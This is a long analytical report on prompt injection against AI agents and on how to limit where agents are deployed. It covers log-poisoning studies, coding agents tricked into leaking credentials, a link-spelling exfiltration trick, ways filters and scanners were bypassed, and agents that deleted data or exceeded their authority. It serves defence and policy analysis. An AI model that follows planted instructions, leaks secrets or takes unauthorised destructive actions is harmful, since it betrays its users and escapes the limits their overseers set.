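Many of these designs leave the hardest decisions to the user. CaMeL requires the user's approval for an unknown recipient because no policy can determine whether a contact has a new address. Approval works if the user reads the request, understands it and would notice something wrong.

An approval request may not reveal an attack. Planted text can lead an assistant to hide private data in an email as invisible characters, which even a careful reader will miss. A coding agent might add a reference to a malicious package without installing it. When the program fails to run, the developer installs the package, and the agent never has to request approval. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also point out that checking an email is easy on a desktop screen but much harder through a voice assistant.

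The evidence that people approve agents' actions out of habit is weaker than the frequent warnings suggest. Willison cites Troy Hunt, a security expert who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues cite research on mental fatigue and on privacy notices in apps. Neither source measures how often people approve an agent's harmful actions. The worry is plausible, and the Progent paper reports tests with a simulated user who approves automatically, but the size of the effect remains uncertain.

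A design that tracks where values come from can at least make approval prompts more informative. A prompt that only says an email is about to be sent tells the user little. CaMeL has the information to add that the address came from the meeting notes and that the user hasn't approved it before. It can also skip the prompt for known recipients, so the user has fewer to click through. Narisetty and colleagues want future tests to report how often each design requires approval, because a low attack success rate doesn't show how much work the design leaves to the user.

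## Selling language models for security while deploying them widely

Restrictive designs keep strangers' text away from powerful tools. A security product can't easily do this, because it has to read what attackers write. An assistant for security analysts reads records of attempted break-ins, and a code reviewer reads changes that strangers propose. Some of these products also hold passwords or can run commands, so an attacker may gain more by misleading one of them than by misleading an ordinary chatbot.

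Anthropic, Google and Microsoft sell both agents that give companies more to defend and models that help with the defence, which creates a commercial tension. Anthropic's Claude Code writes software, for example, and its Claude Code Security Review checks software for flaws. Selling both isn't improper in itself, since Microsoft has long sold an operating system along with antivirus software. But buyers need to know whether the combination makes them safer, and who pays for the damage if it doesn't.

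### Logs that attackers help to write

Companies increasingly use language models to sort and summarise server logs, which record events such as page visits and failed logins. If an attacker tries to log in under a made-up username, the server records that name, and a model may read it later. The attacker can therefore plant text for the model to read without having an account, and the company can't simply discard the entry because it is evidence of the attack.

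Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested this on GPT-4o-mini. They generated log entries that recorded attacks and planted four kinds of text in them. The model had to label each entry as malicious or benign, summarise it, or recommend a response. The table gives the success rate of whichever kind of text worked best, with 120 malicious entries per test.

| Defence | Wrong label | Misleading summary | Unsafe recommendation |
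|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 96% | 39% |
| Marking log fields as untrusted | 17% | 75% | 37% |
| Marking, plus a filter for suspicious phrases | 22% | 35% | 21% |
| Marking, plus a fixed choice of answers | 33% | 38% | 20% |

Plain orders to ignore earlier instructions never produced a wrong label. The 68% came from notes written as if by a security administrator, and the 96% from text that imitated the end of the log followed by a verdict. In those summaries the model left out the attack, played it down or wrote that no action was needed.

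Pandey and Bhujang report that their strongest defence, the fixed choice of answers, cut the average attack success rate from 26.6% to 11.8%. But that average includes a kind of text that never worked, and an attacker would use one that does. Against the best attack, the fixed choice did no better overall than the phrase filter, because a model that has already accepted a false note will pick the wrong answer from the list.

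The test used one older model and artificial logs. It also didn't compare the model with an analyst working alone, who might miss more attacks than a misled model does. It therefore can't show that a security team would be better off without the model.

In *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial models on 12,847 log entries, about a fifth of which contained planted text. The planted text was meant to hide activity, raise false alarms, leak information or take over the model's answer, and it succeeded 83.4% of the time on average. Attacks that split an instruction across several entries, to evade filters that check one entry at a time, succeeded 76.4% of the time. Combining input filters, hardened prompts and output checks reduced the success rate to 8.4%.

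That remaining 8.4% matters because an intruder can create many log entries with almost no effort. LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs* describes how an intruder could also plant entries that raise a false alarm and distract analysts from the real target. But a username that contains a message to an AI is a strong sign of an attack, if a person or an ordinary program notices it.

In *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026), planted content contaminated 98.9% of security analysis runs, compared with 36.7% for information retrieval and 27.8% for code recommendations. The paper suggests that security tasks focus the model's attention on following detailed instructions. The way contamination was measured may also partly explain the high rate, because the main detector looks for similarity in meaning and a good security analysis would naturally discuss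 the suspicious text.

### When the log reader can run commands

When an agent only writes a summary, a person still makes the decision, even if the agent was misled. Some companies, however, let agents repair the faults they find in logs. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models in this role with 32 planted texts, five times each. Many of the texts looked like a company's own repair instructions inside an error report. An outsider could plant one by entering input that makes an application fail, since applications often copy such input into the log. The test software recorded the agents' commands without running them.

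Llama 3.3 70B issued the planted command exactly as written in 86.2% of runs, GPT-4o in 52.5%, Claude Opus 4.6 in 8.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. When the developer instructed the agents to investigate but not fix anything, Llama's rate fell to 30.0% and no other model exceeded 1.9%. This precaution is easy and effective for most of the models, but it means the agents can't make repairs automatically.

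The attacks probably affected Sonnet despite its score of zero. It flagged an injection in 71.9% of runs, but in 19.4% it issued some other command that Shah classed as dangerous, and it issued none in 50 runs on harmless logs. Opus issued dangerous commands about as often on harmless logs (18%) as on poisoned ones (15.6%), which suggests that it was too ready to make changes. Gemini 2.5 Pro once recognised a planted command as suspicious and removed the address that would have received stolen data, but issued the rest, which would have changed a setting on a live system if the test software had run it.

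Shah also ran the texts through filters that companies sell to stop such attacks. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield flagged one of the 32 and Google's Model Armor flagged none, although both detected the same texts when they appeared outside the log. Amazon's filter didn't inspect tool results. Shah works at Amazon but did the study independently.

When Shah reported the Model Armor result, Google replied that "safety guardrail bypasses in our AI products are not in scope" for its bounty programme. Google has a reasonable case for not paying for each bypass, since Nasr and colleagues had already shown that adaptive attacks usually get past Model Armor. But customers who pay for a filter need to know how much it misses, and excluding bypasses from the programme gives researchers less reason to measure this.

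Developers can also limit the damage as the previous section described. In *Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* (2026), a model writes a program to search the logs, and the program runs in a sandbox with no outbound connections, so an attacker who plants text in the logs can't use the program to send them out. The planted text might still lead the model to write a search that skips the attacker's entries, so the designers suggest generating the program several times and comparing the results.

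### Three coding agents that leaked credentials

Claude Code Security Review, which GitHub projects can run automatically on each proposed change, is the clearest case of a security product turned against its user. Guan (2026) found in *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* that the tool pasted the title of a proposed change straight into the model's prompt. The tool also let the agent run commands and access the project's credentials. When Guan put instructions in a title, the agent collected the credentials, including the key to the project's paid Anthropic account, and published them in its review as a "security finding".

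Guan and two researchers at Johns Hopkins University, Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong, then tried the same approach on two general programming agents. For one of them, Google's Gemini CLI Action, the researchers added a fake section of "trusted" content that overrode the real safety instructions. The agent answered a problem report by publicly posting its own Gemini key.

GitHub's Copilot Agent was harder to attack because GitHub had added three protections outside the model:

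- A filter removed credentials from the environment in which the agent ran commands. The agent could still read them from a related program that the filter didn't cover.
- A scanner looked for credentials in the agent's changes. It missed them after the agent encoded them.
- A firewall blocked unapproved sites. The agent saved the credentials to GitHub itself, which the firewall had to allow.

None of these protections limited the agent to the access its task required. The attack on Copilot needed a person to assign the problem report to the agent, but the instructions were in a comment that GitHub doesn't display. The other two attacks could start as soon as a stranger submitted something.

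It isn't clear how many projects were exposed. By default, GitHub withholds a project's credentials when an outsider proposes a change from their own copy of the code. Guan notes that some projects override this but doesn't say how many.

### Bounties without public warnings

Guan lists what each company paid and how it responded. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* also reports what Google changed.

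| Company | Bounty | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $100 | Rated the flaw critical (9.4 out of 10), blocked one command and expanded its documentation |
| Google | $1,337 | Added protective instructions to the prompt |
| GitHub | $500 | Called it a known "architectural limitation" and said it was exploring further restrictions |

GitHub first closed the report as a known issue that it couldn't reproduce. It reopened the report after Guan used the product's code to show that its designers had tried to prevent this kind of leak.

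*Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026) reports that none of the three companies published a security advisory or requested a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reports the same. The companies didn't answer Lyons's questions. Guan's disclosure confirms the payments and gives no CVE numbers, but doesn't discuss their absence.

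The omission matters most when customers choose which version of the software to run. Guan told Lyons that some users had pinned their projects to a vulnerable version and might never learn of the problem. Security teams often check their installed software against CVEs, so they could easily miss a flaw that has none. An advisory is less important for Copilot Agent, which GitHub runs on its own servers and can fix for everyone at once.

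Anthropic answered that the reviewer "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Its documentation now advises using the tool only on trusted changes, and having a maintainer approve outside contributions before it runs. This advice is honest and gives users a way to protect themselves, but it also removes much of the reason to buy an automatic security reviewer, because changes from strangers most need checking. Guan told SecurityWeek that the attack should still work in principle with different wording, since Anthropic had blocked one command without reducing the agent's access. He didn't try a full bypass of the fix.

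Disclosure has since improved in at least one case. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, researchers presented new attacks on Claude Code, Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex, and had tested them in the companies' own GitHub projects. eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* reports that Anthropic issued several patches and then a CVE. PointGuard AI's *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD* adds that nobody had confirmed widespread use of these attacks at the time.

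### How many flaws have models helped to fix?

The same models can find serious flaws in ordinary software. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos, its strongest family of models for security work. By July these organisations had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Anthropic's own scans of open-source software had found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the total were of high or critical severity.

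Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports that more than 9,300 patches have been released so far, about 7% of the total. Even so, 9,300 repairs in half a year is a benefit if the figure is right. It comes from Anthropic's survey of 33 of its own partners. Anthropic expects the true number of vulnerabilities to be at least five times higher, because the count leaves out most partners.

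Outsiders can check more of the open-source work because Anthropic publishes a ledger of it. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in November. Anthropic had made 7,349 of them public and marked 217 as fixed. It had added nearly 12,000 findings since September but only 15 fixes.

The 37,966 and 5,500 figures measure different things. Anthropic explains on its dashboard that the larger count starts with every candidate its models propose, before a person has checked it. The 217 fixes are 0.6% of the 37,966 findings, but some of those findings are duplicates or mistakes, and many haven't reached anyone who could fix them. In September, VulnCheck calculated that only 9.8% had reached a project's maintainers.

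Whoever finds a flaw usually keeps it private for up to 90 days while the software's owner prepares a patch, so published counts lag behind discoveries, as Anthropic pointed out in its first report on the project. This delay can explain the missing fixes for flaws found in September, but not for most of those found in April. The main limit is how quickly people can confirm each report, write a patch and test it, and many open-source maintainers are volunteers.

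The reports waste less of maintainers' time when more of them are correct. By May, Anthropic and six outside security firms had assessed 1,752 findings rated high or critical and judged more than 90% of them valid, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic: Claude Mythos identified 10,000+ software flaws*. But the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports weren't vulnerabilities. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) covers the same analysis by VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity. The two results are compatible, because curl is one project and its reports came from a scanner that leaves more of the checking to maintainers.

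VulnCheck also attributes 442 CVEs to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total, and knows of attacks using only two of them. The low number of attacks could mean that people repaired the flaws before attackers used them, which is the project's purpose, but it could equally mean that the flaws weren't worth attacking.

Companies that pay outsiders for bug reports are also receiving many more of them. The Next Web's *AI is flooding bug bounties* reports that Microsoft paid 562 researchers a record of more than $20 million in its latest bounty year. The year before, it paid 344 researchers about $17 million. Apple limited how many reports one researcher can file. A volunteer project may not have the staff to handle more reports, as Microsoft does.

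### When the same models write the code

Coding assistants make the number of flaws found harder to interpret, because they add new code for scanners to check. Suppose a company's programmers introduce 100 flaws a year and find 60 of them, leaving 40. An assistant then doubles the amount of code they produce without changing the number of flaws per line. They now introduce 200 flaws a year, and a better scanner finds 70% of them, or 140. The scanner's maker can truthfully advertise that the company finds more than twice as many flaws as before, but 60 flaws now remain instead of 40.

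The result would reverse if the assistant made half as many mistakes per line as people do. Counting flaws in AI-written code can't settle this without a human baseline, since people write insecure code too. To test this fairly, researchers would give the same tasks to programmers with and without an assistant, and have reviewers look for flaws without knowing who wrote what. They would also need to measure how much code each group ships.

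If a vendor sells one model to write code and a related model to review it, both may overlook the same kind of mistake. Attackers can also try to mislead the reviewing model, as they did in the programs that Cloudflare found. A company can reduce both risks by keeping some checks that don't use a language model.

### Attackers use models too

A defender who refuses to use language models will still face attackers who use them. ProPublica describes a call on which Microsoft engineers discussed the possibility that adversaries would know about the company's bugs a day after a release. National security experts expected Glasswing to give defenders some time to repair flaws before attackers had similar models. If they were right, defenders who patch slowly will lose the benefit of that time.

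Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, rejects the claim that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, the head start was shorter than Anthropic suggested, and restricting access to Mythos protects less. Since October, Anthropic has required applicants for Mythos to qualify for one of three levels of access, with the fewest limits for a small group that tests systems such as power grids. Safeguards on the general models can also hinder defenders. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, which the company says it achieved without weakening protection.

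Attackers' agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection. In *Prompt Injections for Defense*, Schneier (2026) describes how researchers at the security company Tracebit placed text next to passwords and keys stored on Amazon's cloud. The text was a request for something the attacking model's safety rules forbid, such as help with a biological weapon, and it often made the agent stop. The method fails against models without such rules, which attackers can run on their own computers. An intruder might also put the same kind of text in a log or a piece of malware so that the defender's model refuses to analyse it.

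### Do sellers have the wrong incentives?

A company that sells agents earns money as customers adopt them. If an agent leaks a customer's credentials, the customer has to replace them, investigate the break-in and perhaps compensate its own users. In the three GitHub cases, for example, the stolen credentials belonged to the projects that ran the agents. The seller therefore has less reason than the customer to delay a launch, limit what an agent can reach or publicise a flaw.

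Guan makes the disclosure part of this argument. Schneier makes a related argument about publicity, calling Glasswing a "fantastic PR move" and objecting that Anthropic asks the public to trust results it won't release in detail. He wrote that in June, before the October figures, but outsiders still can't verify what the partners reported.

The small bounties are weaker evidence than they seem, because bounty programmes often pay little for problems that a company already knows about, and Guan's report wasn't the first sign that models follow planted text. Still, Anthropic's payment of $100 for a flaw it rated critical does suggest that the company didn't want to encourage many more reports of that kind.

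Sellers also have a reason to invest in security because they lose business if customers stop trusting their agents. This incentive works only if customers hear about failures and can trace them to the product, so the argument supports publishing advisories as well as defending the sellers. Some sellers do publish unflattering evidence. Anthropic reports successful attacks on its own models in its system cards, and according to the headline of *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection*, one vendor's card predicted the GitHub flaws. But system cards reach people who study models, and a maintainer who installed a code reviewer last year is more likely to see a security alert.

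Defenders have good reason to use models because attackers use them, but that doesn't justify every product. A company can have Mythos search its code for flaws without letting an agent with live credentials read messages from strangers.

### Measuring the net effect

Counts of discovered flaws can't show whether defenders are better off. The number of serious flaws that remain unpatched and the time between finding a flaw and installing its patch would be more informative. If models speed up discovery for everyone but patching stays slow, attackers may gain more than defenders.

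The speed of attacks matters for the same reason. The Cloud Security Alliance states that attackers exploit 28.3% of CVEs within 24 hours of disclosure, but the percentage probably refers only to flaws that attackers are known to have used. If it applied to all of the roughly 88,000 CVEs that VulnCheck's numbers imply for this year, about 25,000 flaws would be under attack within a day of disclosure.

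The best evidence would come from comparing similar organisations before and after they adopt these products. Insurers or regulators could collect the number of break-ins, their cost and how long each went unnoticed, including break-ins that started with the security product itself. Companies that adopt early may have better security teams, so a simple comparison could overstate the products' benefits. A large company could avoid this by introducing a tool in randomly chosen departments first. It would also need to record how many hours its staff spend checking the model's reports, because false reports take time away from patching.

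## The case for limiting where agents are placed

Companies have to decide where to put agents before anyone has measured whether the benefits outweigh the harm. The argument for keeping agents out of some jobs, or giving them less access there, has four premises:

1. Nobody can rule out that planted text will mislead an agent.
2. The harm a misled agent can do depends on its access.
3. Some of that harm can't be undone.
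4. In some jobs, the benefit of using an agent doesn't justify the risk of such harm.

The argument needs the last premise because people often accept a small risk of permanent harm, for instance when they drive.

Opponents of limiting where agents are placed reject different parts of the argument. Anthropic comes close to denying that attackers can still mislead its newest coding agents. The designers of systems such as CaMeL accept that attackers may mislead the model, but deny that access alone determines the harm, because ordinary software can check each action. Someone who relies on backups, or on a bank's power to recall a payment, denies that the harm is permanent. Sergey (2026), in *OpenClaw proved high-agency AI works*, calls blocking powerful agents the wrong response, in effect denying that the risk outweighs the benefit. He writes for Adversa AI, a security vendor with a commercial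 interest in companies adopting agents.

### Will better models make limits unnecessary?

The best evidence that they will comes from August 2026, when Anthropic made auto mode the default for most Claude Code plans. Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code on 72 injection scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen. In the results, which Willison quotes, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models running auto mode. Cat Wu of Anthropic had said a few weeks earlier that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack".

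This is a good result, but with zero successes in 72 scenarios, attacks could still succeed in up to about 4% of such scenarios, at the 95% confidence level. If the testers didn't adapt their attacks to auto mode, Nasr and colleagues' work suggests that a determined attacker would do better.

Willison wants more independent confirmation and suggests an attack that auto mode might miss. In this attack, a software package comes with instructions to run a setup program before testing the package, and the setup program steals the developer's data. Running setup programs is a normal part of a coding agent's work, so a classifier might not block the command.

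It's still true that nobody can rule out injection, but this is a weak claim, since nobody can rule out most kinds of accident either. David C writes that if a system's security can't tolerate the risk that remains after precautions, it "may not be a good use case for LLMs". On this view, better models make more jobs suitable for agents. A company should review its limits when it changes models, and relax them if the evidence supports it.

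Willison is stricter and calls 99% a failing grade in application security, because an attacker will look for the remaining 1%. That standard is right for an agent that controls a bank account, where one successful attack can make up for thousands of failed ones, but too strict for an agent that sorts newsletters.

### Willison's lethal trifecta

Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) cites a Gartner forecast that the average Fortune 500 company will run 150,000 agents within two years. Even if the true number is a tenth of that, companies couldn't review each agent in depth, so they need simple rules for where agents can be deployed.

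In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) proposed the best-known rule, which is that an agent shouldn't combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An attacker can easily steal data from an agent that has all three. Willison wrote the rule mainly for people who connect tools themselves, often through MCP. Vendors can't fix a combination that a user has put together, though they can fix leaks in their own products.

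He usually recommends removing the agent's ability to send data out, because that reduces its usefulness the least. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode takes this approach. Stuckey says the mode isn't meant for everyone because it removes some functionality, so it protects only the users who decide they need it.

It is difficult to block every route by which an agent can send data out. Claude's chat assistant had a tool that could open a web address only if the user had typed it, a search had returned it, or it appeared on a page the tool had already opened. In July 2026 Willison described how Ayush Paul got around this rule. Paul built a website with a link for each letter of the alphabet and a notice asking AI assistants to spell out their user's name by following the links. Claude did so, and Paul's server recorded each letter. He also obtained the user's home city and employer. Anthropic then stopped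 the tool from following links on pages it had opened.

The trifecta covers data theft but not destruction. Suppose a coding agent reads bug reports from strangers and can delete files, but has no network connection. It passes Willison's test because it can't send data out, but a planted instruction could still make it wipe the project.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta and covers this case. Meta's rule allows an agent at most two of these properties in one session:

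- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

The coding agent in the example has all three, so Meta would require a person to approve its actions, or some other reliable check.

Meta applies the rule to an email assistant. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, or work in a test mailbox that contains nothing private. It could also read everything but send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. Each version prevents a stranger's email from making the assistant forward private mail to the stranger. But an email from a trusted sender may still be malicious, because an attacker may have taken over the sender's account. The Morris II worm spread in a similar way, through the victims' own assistants.

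The rule can also permit harm to people other than the user. One of Meta's examples is a research assistant that browses without the user's logins, reads any page and can fill in forms on any site. Planted text could make it post fake reviews or flood a small shop's website with requests. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't address spam, the agent's own mistakes or false information in its answers. However, Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes a diagram that labels every combination of two properties "Safe".

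Meta's exception for human approval is a larger weakness. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues could only infer from other fields that people approve requests out of habit, but Anthropic has now measured it in a study that Willison cites. While 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it.

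People in a paid study may be less careful than people protecting their own files. Anthropic also had a reason to publish the result, because auto mode would have blocked 89% of the same commands. But even if real users refused three times as often, most would still approve the command.

### Refrain, restrict, trap

Neither of these rules excludes any particular job. Marcus and Hamiel, in *LLMs + Coding Agents = Security Nightmare*, go further. Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, and Nathan Hamiel is a security researcher. In August 2025 they recommended a rule that Hamiel had proposed earlier:

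- Refrain from using language models in high-risk or safety-critical settings.
- Restrict what they can access and run.
- Trap their inputs and outputs, meaning inspect them for attacks or leaked data.

Some argue that the best defence against attacks on coding agents would be not to use them, though they doubt many developers will resist using coding agents.

Their rule doesn't define "high-risk", and a job can look much safer than it is. Hamiel and Nils Amiet attacked CodeRabbit, a popular service that reviews code. They added a configuration file to a project, which made one of CodeRabbit's tools run their code on the company's server. There they found a key that gave them read and write access to more than a million code projects. CodeRabbit fixed the flaw after the two reported it.

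This was an ordinary software flaw, not a prompt injection, but an agent that could read the same key could do the same damage if planted text misled it. Few customers would have put a code reviewer in the high-risk category, and none could have restricted what CodeRabbit's server held. A company that follows the rule for its own agents can still be harmed through the access a supplier has collected.

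David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger isn't allowed to delete the user's files or pay from the user's account, so an agent that has read the stranger's email shouldn't be able to either. This one rule covers theft, destruction and payments. It is also the most restrictive of these rules, because an assistant that had read a stranger's meeting request couldn't then look at the user's calendar.

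### Can companies narrow access instead?

Restrictive designs are a middle course between banning agents from a job and giving them all the access they request. *Agentic AI and Security* (2025) recommends breaking up a task so that each part lacks at least one element of the trifecta. For example, one agent could search the web without access to any private data, and another could use the results to write an internal report.

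This works only if the company also controls what passes between the agents. If the web agent passes free text to the agent that has the private data, that text can contain a planted instruction. Type-directed privilege separation avoids this problem by never passing free text.

Meta allows an agent to browse the web and then open internal systems, provided that its ability to communicate is turned off before it opens them. Any text an attacker planted on a web page would still be in the agent's context window, so the agent must also lose the ability to change those systems. Otherwise the text could lead it to delete records.

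OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly argues for deploying agents within limits. A valid credential may let an agent into a system, but it doesn't determine what the agent is allowed to do there. OpenAI therefore wants security teams to verify whom an agent is acting for and keep its tasks within permitted bounds.

These proposals are a good reply to anyone who wants to ban agents from every important job. They are also compatible with the argument for limits, which includes narrowing what agents can do. But some jobs need an agent to read free text and take powerful actions based on it. CaMeL completed none of the tasks in AgentDyn, where agents had to change their plans partway through. If the only restricted agent that is safe enough can't do the job, a company still has to choose between using an unsafe agent and using none.

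### What government agencies advise

On 1 May 2026 the cyber security agencies of Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance. These countries share intelligence as the "Five Eyes", and according to Crowell & Moring this was their first joint guidance on agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) divides the risks into five categories:

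| Category | Example of what can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its job requires |
| Design and configuration | Software checks permissions once at startup and never again |
| Behaviour | An agent reaches its goal in a way nobody wanted, or an attacker manipulates it |
| Structure | One error or compromised agent affects the others connected to it |
| Accountability | Nobody can work out which part of the system caused an action |

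The agencies write that "organisations should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". They also advise against ever giving agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. Before adopting an agent for a repetitive task, an organisation should consider other solutions, including dropping the task if it has little value.

The guidance doesn't define "low-risk" exactly, but it tells organisations to classify each action by its potential impact, its likelihood and whether they can reverse it. A person should have to approve any action where a mistake would have serious consequences, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

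The agencies also describe how to approve "high stakes" actions using several agents and a person, which would be unnecessary if everyone followed the limit to low-risk tasks. They probably mean low-risk use to be the default until security practices and standards mature. The guidance has no legal force, although Crowell & Moring thinks it could influence what the US government requires from its suppliers.

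Much of the case for limiting where agents are placed would apply even if prompt injection disappeared, because agents have also exceeded their authority with no attacker present. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) commented on an assistant that had booked gym classes for its user earlier than the gym allowed and had removed another customer from a waiting list, which it couldn't reverse. Crowell & Moring describes an agent that deleted a company's production data despite instructions not to run destructive commands. Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race* (2026) reports a 13-hour outage at Amazon Web Services after a person gave an agent the wrong permissions and it deleted a live environment. Limiting agents' access reduces the damage from such mistakes as well as from attacks.

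After the gym incident, the Australian agency gave individuals the same advice it gave organisations, which was to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Many people already do more than that, for instance by giving AI access to their email.

### An agent that handles invoices

To illustrate privilege risks, the agencies imagine an agent that manages purchases and has broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker who takes over a minor tool the agent uses can then change contracts and approve payments, and these actions appear in the logs as a trusted agent's normal work.

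To compare limits in a simpler case, suppose a company receives 300 invoices a month by email and keeps $400,000 in its account. A clerk spends six minutes on each invoice: two recording the details, two setting up the payment, and two checking and approving it. That is 30 hours a month. Of the invoices, 240 come from known suppliers and are for less than $2,000.

The company could give an agent one of four levels of authority. The last column shows how many of the 30 hours the clerk would still have to work, which is the value lost by restricting the agent.

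| What the agent may do | Worst result of one successful injection | Hours lost |
|---|---|---|
| Read invoices and record the details | The agent records false bank details, and the clerk pays the attacker up to $400,000 | 20 |
| Draft payments for approval | The clerk approves a payment of up to $400,000 to the attacker | 10 |
| Pay known suppliers under a cap | The company pays known suppliers up to $10,000 that it doesn't owe | 6 |
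| Pay anyone | The agent sends $400,000 to the attacker | 0 |

Ordinary software limits the capped agent to $2,000 per payment and $10,000 per day. The software takes bank details from a supplier list that the agent can't edit, and someone reviews the payments every evening. If the agent could edit the list, it could add the attacker as a supplier, and without a daily limit it could make hundreds of small payments. The attacker may be one of the known suppliers, but then the company at least knows whom to pursue.

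The agents that only read or draft can cause the same loss as the agent that can pay anyone, but only if the clerk also makes a mistake. Anthropic's study suggests that a clerk's approval may be a weak safeguard. In this example, the capped agent saves more time than the drafting agent and has a much smaller worst-case loss, even though no one approves its payments in advance. Approval would work better if the screen warned the clerk whenever the bank details didn't match the supplier list.

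Critics of limits can fairly object that restrictions have a cost every month, while an attack may never come. Here the cost is small. Letting the agent pay anyone would save six more hours a month than the cap does. If the clerk's time costs $40 an hour, that is $2,880 a year. It would also raise the worst loss by $390,000. The saving and the expected extra loss are equal when the yearly chance of losing the whole balance is

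2,880 / 390,000 = 0.74%

or about one in 135. If the chance is higher, the company loses money on average by removing the cap. The clerk who handles the other 60 invoices might also fall for a fake one, so the relevant figure is how much the agent adds to that chance. Attackers can send as many invoices as they like, and few companies could show that their agent's risk is below one in 135.

The right limits depend on the business. An insurer pays claims to new people every day, so restricting its agent to a list of known payees would remove most of the agent's value. The insurer could still cap each payment and have software check the claimant's name against the policy. An unlimited agent would make sense only if its benefits were much larger or the company could reliably recover its money.

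### Are employees any safer?

Employees fall for fake invoices too, so it would be unfair to demand that an agent never fail. For jobs where a mistake does little harm and is easy to correct, an agent only needs to do about as well as the person it replaces. Anthropic's comparison of auto mode with human testers suggests that software can judge some dangerous commands better than people can.

Companies limit their employees' authority. A junior clerk can usually pay only certain amounts to certain recipients, and large payments often need a second signature. Comparing agents to employees therefore supports giving agents similar limits.

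Agents may need tighter limits than employees, partly because a planted text that misleads one agent has a good chance of working on others that use the same model, as Dziemian and colleagues' reruns suggest. A fraudster who deceives one clerk can't count on the same email working on the next. The clerk can also explain afterwards what went wrong, but the Five Eyes agencies warn that an agent's decisions may be hard to reconstruct.

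### Bans on OpenClaw

Some organisations have already barred an agent from their systems. OpenClaw, a free personal agent by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger, spread quickly in early 2026. It can read a user's messages and files, run commands and install skills. Jason Grad, who runs a startup with 20 employees, told them to keep it off company hardware and away from work accounts. CloudOne Digital's *Company-Wide Security Alert* banned OpenClaw because it can take so many kinds of action on a user's behalf.

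Reports of bans at larger companies are less clear. According to OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans* (2026), an AI-generated summary, Meta banned the software. Sergey adds Google and the South Korean company Naver. But in the Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenClaw Security Fears Lead Meta, Other AI Firms To Restrict Its Use*, one Meta executive warned his team that anyone who put OpenClaw on a normal work laptop could be fired, so the rule may have applied only to that team.

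In March 2026 Bloomberg reported that Chinese government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, had received notices about OpenClaw. According to details quoted in Slashdot's *China Moves To Curb OpenClaw AI Use At Banks, State Agencies*, some employees couldn't install it on office computers or on personal phones that used the company's network, while other notices required only prior approval. Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, and Reuters couldn't immediately verify the report (Parashuraman, 2026). Public measures in the same period were milder. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* reports that a national vulnerability database published security guidelines and the central bank warned about AI in finance.

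It isn't clear whether any of these bans lasted. In May 2026 the Chinese government published a policy to promote agents and set safety principles for them, as part of a national plan to reach 90% AI integration in key industries by 2030. The notices could still be in force, because a government can promote agents in general while keeping one unvetted product off its office computers.

Bans can also lead employees who find an agent useful to run it on their own devices, where the company has no logs and can't limit its access. This is a realistic worry because Check Point Research found that many workplace AI applications lack official approval. Sergey is right that a ban alone isn't a security strategy, and a company that bans one agent should offer a safer one for the same work.

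The worry applies much less to limits that the company enforces on its own systems. If a bank account requires a second person to approve every new payee, it has the same protection whether the payment request comes from an approved agent, a secret one or the clerk.
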